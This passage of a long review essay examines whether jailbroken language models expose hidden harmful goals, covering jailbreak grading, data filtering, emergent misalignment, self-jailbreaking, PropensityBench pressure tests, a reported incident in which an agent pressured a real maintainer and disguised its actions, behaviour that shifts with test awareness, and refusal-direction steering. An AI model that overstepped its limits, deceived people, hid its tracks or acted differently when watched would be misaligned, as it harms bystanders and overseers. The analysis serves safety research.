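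Zhu and colleagues all work for the company whose models they tested, and they withheld the full text of the jailbreaks, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. Their conclusion doesn't flatter the company, though, because they advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful to criminals. A more serious limitation is that they tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions. They assume that the losses would be similar on harmful requests, but a model that gave vaguer answers than it could to those requests would still look fully capable on this test. The study therefore shows that a jailbreak needn't confuse a strong model, but not that a jailbroken model does its best on harmful requests.

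Jailbreaks may reduce ability more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 act as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions. However, the agents repeatedly stopped using the codes they had been told to use, and the researchers expect that a better-adapted attack could preserve more of the ability.

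### Real knowledge and harmful-sounding text

A strong model may keep nearly all its ability when jailbroken and still know little about the crime in question. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reported that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations in which the model invented its harmful instructions. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, set jailbreaks aside and tested the knowledge directly. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models questions about drugs, weapons and financial fraud, drawn from manuals and underground forums.

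When the models had to recall the material themselves, they produced only about 17–28% of the expected key terms. They answered roughly 62–67% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They saw each multiple-choice question three times with the options reordered, and chose correctly all three times on 48–58% of questions and at least once on 82–84%.

Yan and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of considerable latent knowledge, but guessing accounts for most of it. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Then

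P(right all three times) = k + (1 − k)/64

P(right at least once) = k + (1 − k)(1 − 0.75³).

If the first probability is between 48% and 58%, the second should be between about 78% and 82%, only slightly below the reported result. The share of questions the models can reliably answer is probably closer to half than to four-fifths. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may know more.

The same study found that graders often couldn't tell whether an answer contained any real knowledge. The researchers took harmful answers and replaced all the factual content with fabrications, but kept the menacing tone. They ran five published grading methods on each of the four models. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the grader called at least 80% of these answers successful jailbreaks. One method run on one Qwen model made no such errors, while another method made them at least 98% of the time on every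 model.

Graders have improved since, though not evenly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares six of them on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. In one set, none of the 330 answers were refusals, but the human labellers counted only 73 as successes. A grader that looked only for refusals would have reported a success rate of 100% instead of 22%.

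The best grader in Mu's comparison, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with human labellers on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The weakest grader on the set without refusals asks a model for a single overall verdict. It agreed with the labellers 85.5% of the time, but they judged about a third of the answers it called successes to be failures. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 37 earlier jailbreak studies and found that the graders lacked criteria specific to each question. Adding such criteria cut the disagreement between graders by at least 76%.

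Even small error rates matter when a model is hard to jailbreak. JADES wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed attempts in the set that included refusals. If only 1% of attempts on a resistant model really succeeded, a grader with that error rate would report nearly 7%, and about six out of seven reported successes would be false. The actual error rate would probably be lower, since plain refusals are easy to grade. The team behind JADES also made one of the two datasets in Mu's results, and may have built its own idea of success into both the grader and the labels. This is less of a concern because JADES did best on the other dataset too.

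### Trying to remove the ability

One way to test whether a jailbreak shows ability is to remove the ability and see whether a jailbreak can still elicit it. Developers can try to remove it after training, with methods known as unlearning, or they can keep the dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. They also took a model trained on the unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, which is meant to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text.

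The researchers measured knowledge with questions from WMDP Bio, which cover facts that are related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no visible effect on their general knowledge.

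Before any tampering, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered the answers, while the filtered models still didn't know them. The articles had nothing to do with bioweapons, so this is about the clearest available demonstration of an ability that developers had hidden but not removed.

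The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the forbidden subject. These results are harder to interpret, because even a model with no knowledge of the subject would eventually learn it from such text, so the evidence is how quickly the model improves. A model that recovers after a few examples probably had the knowledge already, while one that needs a great many is probably learning the subject for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards added after pretraining consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. Their filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

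The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands. The main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. The models were small, not especially capable, and tested only on questions with fixed answers. It is therefore uncertain how well filtering would work on a much larger model that could infer the missing facts from related science.

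A model can also use knowledge it lacks if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

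### Ignorance and inclination

A model that knows a nerve agent recipe may refuse a jailbroken request for it, while a model that never learned the recipe may try to help and write something useless. A grader that checks the facts gives both a score of zero, because StrongREJECT's formula, like any measure of useful harm, multiplies willingness by quality. If a developer reports only the score, readers can't tell whether the model refused or lacked the knowledge.

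The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are real examples of models that fail from ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues gave them no instruction training, so their low scores on bioweapons questions can't reflect a learned habit of refusing. If such a model had a search tool, its ignorance would offer little protection, and its behaviour would depend on an inclination the test hadn't measured. A tester could distinguish ignorance from refusal by supplying the missing information and asking again. A model that had been refusing might keep refusing, while an ignorant one would start giving correct answers.

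A lenient grader can lead to the reverse mistake. The ignorant model fails the test because it agreed to help and its answer sounded dangerous. That result is some evidence that the model is willing to comply, but it doesn't show whether the model knows any chemistry. In the stop sign example, a model that had never read about saws could write the scene just as willingly and name the wrong tools.

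To learn about a model's inclinations, a tester needs requests that the model is able to fulfil. Insults and threats are suitable because they take no special knowledge, and filtering the training data seems to do much less to prevent them than to remove specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, which had learned from data filtered for harmful text, didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can emerge without any particular document. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering can remove a model's knowledge of virology without much changing its willingness to help an attacker.

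## Whether jailbroken models also misbehave unprompted

Researchers can test the hidden-goal reading by checking whether a jailbroken model does harm that nobody requested, such as giving dangerous advice to a user who only said he was bored. The model should do this if the jailbreak uncovers a harmful goal. If the jailbreak only removes refusal, the model should do harm only when a user asks for it.

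A model could stop refusing and still conceal a harmful goal, so its good behaviour on innocent questions doesn't rule out such a goal. But anyone who argues this can't also claim that the jailbreak revealed the goal.

### A compliant model and a malicious one

Betley and colleagues made this comparison in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that broad misbehaviour arose from narrow training, not that it appears only in large models.

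They compared the insecure-code model with one they called jailbroken, which was fine-tuned on 98% harmless answers and 2% answers that complied with a harmful request. The blogger yongzx writes in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* that the insecure-code model was more likely to refuse harmful requests than the jailbroken one, but was less safe overall. The wider tests used harmless open questions, factual questions that can catch a model lying, and a benchmark of whether a model acts unethically to earn a higher reward.

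A model can therefore answer harmful requests without doing unrequested harm, or the reverse. A tester who knew only how often each model complied with harmful requests would have misjudged which was more dangerous to a bored user. The jailbroken model also behaved about as the narrow-refusal reading predicts, since it refused much less without becoming generally malicious.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because nearly all of the jailbroken model's training examples showed an assistant behaving well, which may have limited its misbehaviour elsewhere, while the other model was trained to write flawed code without disclosing the flaws. A fairer control would match the share of bad examples. yongzx also points out that the original work used only 56 open-ended questions, and a follow-up by OpenAI researchers used 44. That is enough to detect a broadly hostile model, but it covers few of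 the situations in which a model with a more selective goal might act on it.

### Three routes to the same compliance

Models that comply equally often may still differ in other ways. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to alter two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one copy of each model on examples of harmful answers, rewarded another for producing harmful answers, and edited the weights of a third to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal. All three methods brought the models close to the maximum on a five-point harmfulness scale.

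The researchers then showed the altered models harmful requests and asked whether each request broke safety policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought usable harmful guidance. The models trained with rewards judged the requests much as the original models did, though they would have answered them if asked directly. The models trained on examples largely lost the ability to make these judgements. Editing left Llama's judgements almost intact but weakened Qwen's.

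So a model can classify a request as harmful and still comply, as Andréoletti assumes. But the researchers asked for the judgement separately from the harmful answer, so the judgement may not have affected that answer. To test this, they told the models to reflect on safety before answering. The rewarded Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, and the rewarded Llama's fell from 5.0 to 2.7. If the reward had released a harmful goal, the model would have had little reason to stop when reminded about safety, except perhaps to look safe.

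Kabir and Tiganj conclude that models trained on harmful examples, by contrast, hardly respond to reflection. Their results support this for Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but not for Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the rewarded Llama's.

The table shows how the three routes affected behaviour beyond harmful requests. The last column is the share of questions about nonexistent things that a model answered as if the things were real.

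| Model | Truthfulness test | School mathematics | Accepted nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 62.9% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, trained on examples | 45.9% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Qwen, rewarded | 60.0% | 83.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, edited | 60.2% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama, original | 55.0% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama, trained on examples | 41.4% | 2.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, rewarded | 45.0% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
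| Llama, edited | 50.8% | 77.0% | 12.5% |

Training on examples did the most damage, but a Llama model that can no longer do school mathematics has lost general ability, so its low truthfulness is probably weak evidence about its values. The researchers had to train the example-trained models for longer to make them as compliant as the models trained with rewards, and they acknowledge that this may have caused some of the damage.

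The rewarded Llama is more informative because it kept its mathematical ability. Its truthfulness score still fell by ten percentage points, and its score on a test of social bias fell from 64.1% to 49.1%. Removing refusal this way therefore changed some behaviour unrelated to harmful requests.

Both rewarded models also claimed to have carried out actions they could not perform. Users had asked for the actions, not for lies about them, so nobody requested this harm. It looks more like excessive compliance than malice, because the reward had favoured answers that complied and the models seem to have stopped declining for any reason, including inability. When the researchers added a little training that rewarded admitting such limits, the share of nonexistent things that Llama accepted fell to 2%, lower than in the original model. Its compliance with harmful requests fell only from about 81%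 to 76%. The lying and the harmful compliance therefore seem to be separate habits rather than results of a single bad character.

Models rewarded for harmful answers in a single category, such as crime or deception, also complied with harmful requests in other categories, where their answers averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness. Training on privacy requests carried over less to other categories. In every case a user had asked for the harm, so this was not emergent misalignment.

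The study's nearest equivalent to Betley's open questions is a set of personality questionnaires, some of which measure narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. Training on examples changed the answers most, and rewarding Llama also shifted its answers on these traits. Questionnaires are weak evidence of what a model will do, especially when the model has just learned to go along with whatever it reads.

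The researchers could also reverse some routes more easily than others. Restoring the suppressed refusal signal worked well on the edited models, partly on the rewarded ones, and hardly at all on those trained on examples. This ranking is provisional because the study used only two small models and did not repeat the training runs. The finding that a model can judge a request harmful without refusing it is better supported, because it appeared in both rewarded models.

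### Excuses that the model supplies

Training can make a model comply with harmful requests even when nobody intended it to. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that had been further trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, mostly on mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was fairly low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

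In many cases the chain of thought contained an excuse that the user hadn't offered. One model, asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others assumed the question was hypothetical or for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the excuses resemble those attackers invent. They found none of the phrases typical of these excuses in the training data of one model they examined closely.

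Self-jailbreaking weakens the defence that a user's false story deceived the model, because no user told one in these cases. In more than 85% of them, the model also identified the request as harmful or illegal in the same chain of thought. When the researchers asked directly, the models classified 95–99% of the prompts as unsafe.

Still, little of this points to a harmful goal, since the models did harm only when someone asked for it. With as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning in its training, one model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its skill at reasoning. Yong and Bach suggest that reasoning training makes models more compliant in general and that the excuses then make a request seem less harmful to the model. The excuses can't be the whole explanation, because they appeared in only 20–60% of the cases where the model complied, depending on the model.

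### Retraining and prompting

All of these experiments changed a model's weights, whereas most jailbreaks change only the prompt. Training can create a tendency that the model didn't have before, so the insecure-code model's hostility is poor evidence that the original model was already hostile in some hidden way. For the same reason, unprompted harmful behavior in a retrained model wouldn't show that a prompt could have produced it in the original.

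A model jailbroken by a prompt won't necessarily behave as well as Betley's jailbroken model did. A prompt that tells a model to play a villain, for example, may bring out a generally cruel persona that might cause harm unasked for the rest of the conversation.

A more direct test would jailbreak a model with a prompt and then ask it the innocent questions in the same conversation. The best jailbreaks for this would assign no character, such as translating the harmful request into another language, because a model told to play a villain is following instructions when it volunteers cruelty. If a model jailbroken by translation began giving malicious advice to bored users, that would be hard to explain under the narrow-refusal reading. The tester would also need a control conversation with a harmless request in the same language, in case the model behaves worse in that language even without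 a jailbreak.

### Pressure without a jailbreak

Researchers can also test released models, with refusal intact, for harm that nobody requested. *PropensityBench* does this with AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The tools are simulated, so a model can choose to build a weapon or break into a network even if it couldn't actually do so. The benchmark covers cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an agent copying itself or acquiring resources. It runs each of its 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure.

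In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and two tools that would complete it, one safe and one harmful. The agent's instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always fails, with an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool and not to how the agent used it. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

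The agent has up to twelve turns before any pressure message arrives. If it does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure, with up to twelve turns after each one. Depending on the scenario, the messages concern deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, or weakening oversight. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to board members. A single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts as a failure.

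The table gives results for six of the twelve models. In the last column the forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it are the same.

| Model | No pressure messages | Up to twelve messages | Twelve messages, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
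| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The low rates without pressure messages also don't reflect how much the models differ under pressure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had rates close to Claude Sonnet 4's without the messages, but far higher rates than Claude Sonnet 4 with them.

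Some of the rise may come from having more chances to fail. A run with all the messages has 13 stages, compared with one stage in a run without them. Suppose that GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at every stage. It would then use the tool at some point in

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 47%

of the scenarios, which is almost exactly the observed rate. This is the most that repetition alone could produce, because some scenarios will tempt a model more than others, and repetition then adds less. The same sum gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual rate, so in that model's case the messages must have done something more. A control in which agents receive twelve neutral reminders would show how much.

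The models generally knew the rules they were breaking. When the researchers asked whether the agent was allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. The agents' most common justification for using it was that the task required it.

Neither prediction at the start of the section describes this kind of harm. Nobody asked for it, and the instructions ruled it out, but the agent did it to finish an assigned job. It resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described in jailbreaks, except that the agent is trying to complete its task rather than follow an attacker's instructions. An agent with a harmful goal of its own would presumably sometimes use the dangerous tool even when the safe one worked just as well. The benchmark can't detect that because its safe tool never works.

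### When pressure becomes elicitation

The relevance of these rates to ordinary use depends on how often agents face such situations. Deadlines and broken software are part of most jobs. At the upper end of the benchmark's scale, however, an agent may have less than an hour to prevent a near-total loss, or a 0.01% chance of being caught. Few office assistants will ever receive a message like that, and fewer will receive one after eleven others.

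Even the rate without pressure messages isn't a true default rate, because the agent has a safe tool that never works and a forbidden one that would. Qwen 3 8B's 57.8% is alarming, but it measures how often the model chooses the forbidden tool when the safe one fails, not how often it chooses dangerous tools in general.

Pressure of this kind still differs from a jailbreak, because the researchers wrote the scale in advance and applied the same messages to every model, whereas an attacker keeps changing the input until something works. But the benchmark counts a failure at any stage of a long run, which partly recreates the attacker's advantage of needing to succeed only once. Its headline rate therefore falls between a default rate and an elicited rate.

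The pressure level at which a model fails is more useful than how often it fails overall. In the scenarios where they failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool at an average pressure level of 1.1 out of 12 and GPT-4o at 5.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed under little more pressure than a frustrating day at work would bring, so its failures are fairly good evidence of how it ordinarily behaves when work is difficult. Many of GPT-4o's failures depended on sustained pressure that real users would rarely apply. A developer could also weight each level by how often it occurs in deployment, but would need records of real agents' work to do so.

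All six kinds of pressure raised misuse, over broadly similar ranges across models, though the median scores differed. If a model were trying to protect itself, threats to shut it down should have affected it much more than a tight budget. The results fit a general tendency to take shortcuts better than a drive for survival or power, but they aren't conclusive, because a threat to the agent and a budget cut both make the task more urgent.

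### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, agents took actions that affected real people in a test that used no pressure messages. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

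Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* calls the attacks "unprompted", which needs some qualification. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the agents were told to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, a hidden piece of data that proves success. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. It gave no rules for using the open internet, which the institute had left available so that the agents could download tools.

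So the agents had instructions to attack something, but not these targets, and they had no instructions to deceive people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered the main sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. But nobody had told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

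In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This is similar to *PropensityBench*, where the safe tool always fails. Faulty prompts don't explain every case, since agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute did these runs with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off, so the rate can't be taken as the rate for public products. But a classifier is a filter around the model, and turning it off lets harmful actions through without making the model more inclined to take them. The runs are therefore better evidence about the models than about what customers would see.

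The figure of 10 in 122 also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts, materials and public offers of collaboration that later agents found and used, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

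Unlike a jailbroken model, these agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. They pursued the flag through a series of obstacles, and at least one hid evidence of its actions. That comes closer to pursuing a goal than anything in a typical jailbreak, but the institute had set the goal. The incident shows that the agents were willing to harm bystanders to complete a task, which is dangerous, though it gives little sign that they had aims of their own.

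### Awareness of being tested

How much these runs reveal about the models' values also depends on what the agents believed was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning about whether its surroundings were real: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Yet it appears to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. If so, it resembles the boy in the simulation more than the murderer, though it had good reason to doubt its conclusion. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed and it can't be certain when the agent thought it was in a test.

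The agent's error was clearer in another case that OpenAI disclosed at the same time. Irregular, a security company, was running hacking exercises and told the models that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had given them access, and a fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. This was serious for the site's owner, but it is hardly evidence that the model would knowingly attack a stranger's site.

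A model that suspects a test can distort any estimate of its default rate. Suppose that it takes a share a of test conversations and a share b of real ones to be tests. Let r₁ be its rate of harm when it thinks it is in a test and r₀ its rate when it doesn't. If the conversations are otherwise alike, then

rate in testing − rate in real use = (a − b)(r₁ − r₀).

The error disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use (a = b) or if it behaves the same in both (r₁ = r₀). Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and does harm 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. If it behaves more carefully in the tests it recognises and does harm in only 0.5% of them, testers will measure a rate of 1.4% and underestimate the 5% rate in real use. If it instead assumes that nobody can be hurt in a test and does harm in 20%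 of those it recognises, they will measure 17%, which is too high.

People usually worry about underestimating a model's inclination to misbehave, because a model that concealed a goal would lead them to do so. The cyber tests suggest that overestimating it is also possible. Orne and Evans's hypnosis experiment could have led to a similar overestimate, because its participants seem to have assumed that nobody would get hurt.

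*PropensityBench* has a kind of pressure called evaluation awareness, but it doesn't measure whether models recognise the benchmark as a test. Its messages tell the agent that fewer of its actions are under review and that it is less and less likely to be caught. A test for concealment must change only the signs of observation, and these messages come close to doing that. But they also describe the rules as increasingly ambiguous and come from increasingly senior people, so any of these changes could cause a rise in misuse. A message promising near-total impunity might also convince the agent that it is in a test.

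Testers can reduce the distortion by making tests harder to tell from real use, which brings a closer to b. Access to the live internet made UK AISI's exercise more realistic, but it also let the agents reach real developers. AISI now plans to tighten network controls while trying to keep as much of that realism as it safely can.

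## What changes inside a jailbroken model

Andréoletti's argument depends on whether a model registers that a request is harmful while answering it. Asking the model separately can't show whether it does. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can look for signs of it in the numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes each token of a text through a series of layers, often 32 in a small model. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, with about 4,000 numbers per list in a model of that size. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations depend on all the text so far. A jailbreak made only of text therefore has to work by changing the activations.

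Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference between the averages, (2, 0), is a direction that leads from typical harmless requests towards typical harmful ones. A new request at (2.8, 5) lies 2.8 along that direction, past the halfway point of 2, so it reads as harmful. Its second number is unusual, perhaps because the request is in French, but that doesn't affect the reading. In general, for an activation h and a direction v,

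v = average(harmful) − average(harmless), and reading = h·v / |v|.

Dividing by the length of h as well gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely h's direction matches v's.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels and then apply to new ones. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues trained probes on five open models to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were right about 99% of the time from around the tenth layer onwards. *JailbreakScope* warns that this doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it refuses. A probe could probably also learn to detect whether a request contains a comma, but that wouldn't show that commas cause refusals. To test whether the model uses the difference, researchers change its activations along a direction while it is running, which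 they call steering, and check whether its behaviour changes.

### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether jailbreaks that look nothing alike have similar effects inside a model. The study, first released in 2024, covers four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type of jailbreak, they compared activations at the end of the prompt for the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, and called the average difference a jailbreak vector.

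They then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector made from a single jailbreak type. The vectors also stopped jailbreaks of other types, which would not be expected if each type had its own mechanism. Depending on the vector and the model, between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks still succeeded. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57–71% of them working, and some of the jailbreaks it appeared to stop had only produced garbled replies. The effect carried over between machine-generated gibberish and jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, and between the two causes of failure that Wei and colleagues had proposed.

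Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component, but that component may not be very specific. Each vector contrasts a prompt that the model usually answers with one it usually refuses, so the vectors may have in common only the difference between answering and refusing.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look harmless to the model. They derived a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites in nearly the same words. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the reading along this direction, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But larger drops didn't consistently go with higher success rates. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks caused one of the largest drops, yet it worked on Vicuna 13B only 33% of the time. Giving Qwen 14B an evil persona caused a smaller drop but worked 97% of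 the time. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reported that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Suppressing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, along with a shared core. A single direction is still a useful approximation, but it doesn't capture everything that makes a model refuse.

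*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption among researchers that the refusal direction also measures whether the model takes a request to be harmful. The researchers read the activations of three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the end of the user's words and at the end of the whole input, which includes markers the chat format adds after those words.

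When models mistakenly accepted harmful requests, their internal representations at the end of the user's words still resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the whole input, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly whether the model will refuse it.

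Steering experiments supported the distinction. Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The models had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Steering towards harm changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". If the two directions had represented the same thing, both should have changed the answer.

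The researchers then scored how harmful each request looked to the model at the end of the user's words:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)].

They call this score the model's belief about harmfulness, but it measures only which group of requests the activation resembles more. A positive score means the activation is more like those of the harmful group. The table shows how many successful jailbreaks still had a positive score.

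| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Fixed template around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Suffixes and templates mainly suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place. Persuasion was more likely to remove the harm signal, but templates also removed it in nearly half of the cases on Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues chose zero as the cut-off for convenience and note that the true boundary may lie elsewhere. They identified refusals by stock phrases, so some of the successes may have been empty answers.

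The persuasion results give some support to the critic who said that a model fooled by a false story may still have sound values. But persuasive rewording also changes a request's vocabulary, and softer words might lower the score even if the story itself had no effect.

Zhao and colleagues' distinction also weakens Ball and colleagues' finding about harm, because that finding rests mainly on activations at the end of the input, which may mostly reflect refusal. Ball and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they averaged over the whole prompt, though the measure of harm fell less in three of the four models. But that average includes the jailbreak's own wording, so a long, innocent-looking wrapper could lower it without changing how the model represents the request inside the wrapper.

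### Different jailbreaks, different failures

*HARC* (2026) describes three patterns. A persona template suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. When a second model rewrote the request, the harm signal fell below zero but the refusal signal stayed active. A request disguised as computer code suppressed both signals and looked much like a harmless prompt. In the second pattern, the model answered even though its refusal signal was active, so that signal evidently doesn't determine on its own whether the model refuses.

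The results from He and colleagues may be consistent with this, even though their probes in the final layers still classified jailbreaks rewritten by a second model as harmful. Those probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model mostly represents refusal, so they may have been detecting refusal rather than harm. Both studies also found that disguising a request as code was among the most effective ways to make it look safe.

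He and colleagues also measured attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. In Llama 2 7B, one head pushes the output strongly towards refusal and another towards agreement. They scaled the refusal head's activity so that it was 1 on plain harmful requests. A jailbreak that nests stories inside one another reduced it to 0.10. A machine-generated suffix left it at 1.00 but raised the agreement head from −0.02 to 0.98. The suffix is therefore an exception to their claim that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal components. It seems to have outweighed the refusal head's push without weakening it, much as Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives would suggest.

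The signals can also change after the model begins to answer. *HARC* found that the harm and refusal signals both rose strongly during answers to the persona template and to the rewritten request, but according to the paper, this came too late to change the model's course. So Andréoletti's premise may be true of these jailbreaks once the model is answering, even where it hadn't registered the harm at the start.

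His argument is weaker for some translations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages in three models, found that the main refusal direction worked across many languages. But in the models' weakest languages, harmful and harmless requests were barely distinguishable along that direction. The study attributes this to a collapse in how the models represent harm, not to a fault in the refusal direction. A model that answers in such a language may not have recognised the request as harmful, and may not have understood it well enough to give a useful answer. This explanation doesn't apply when the request is translated into a language the model reads well.

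### Distance from the assistant persona

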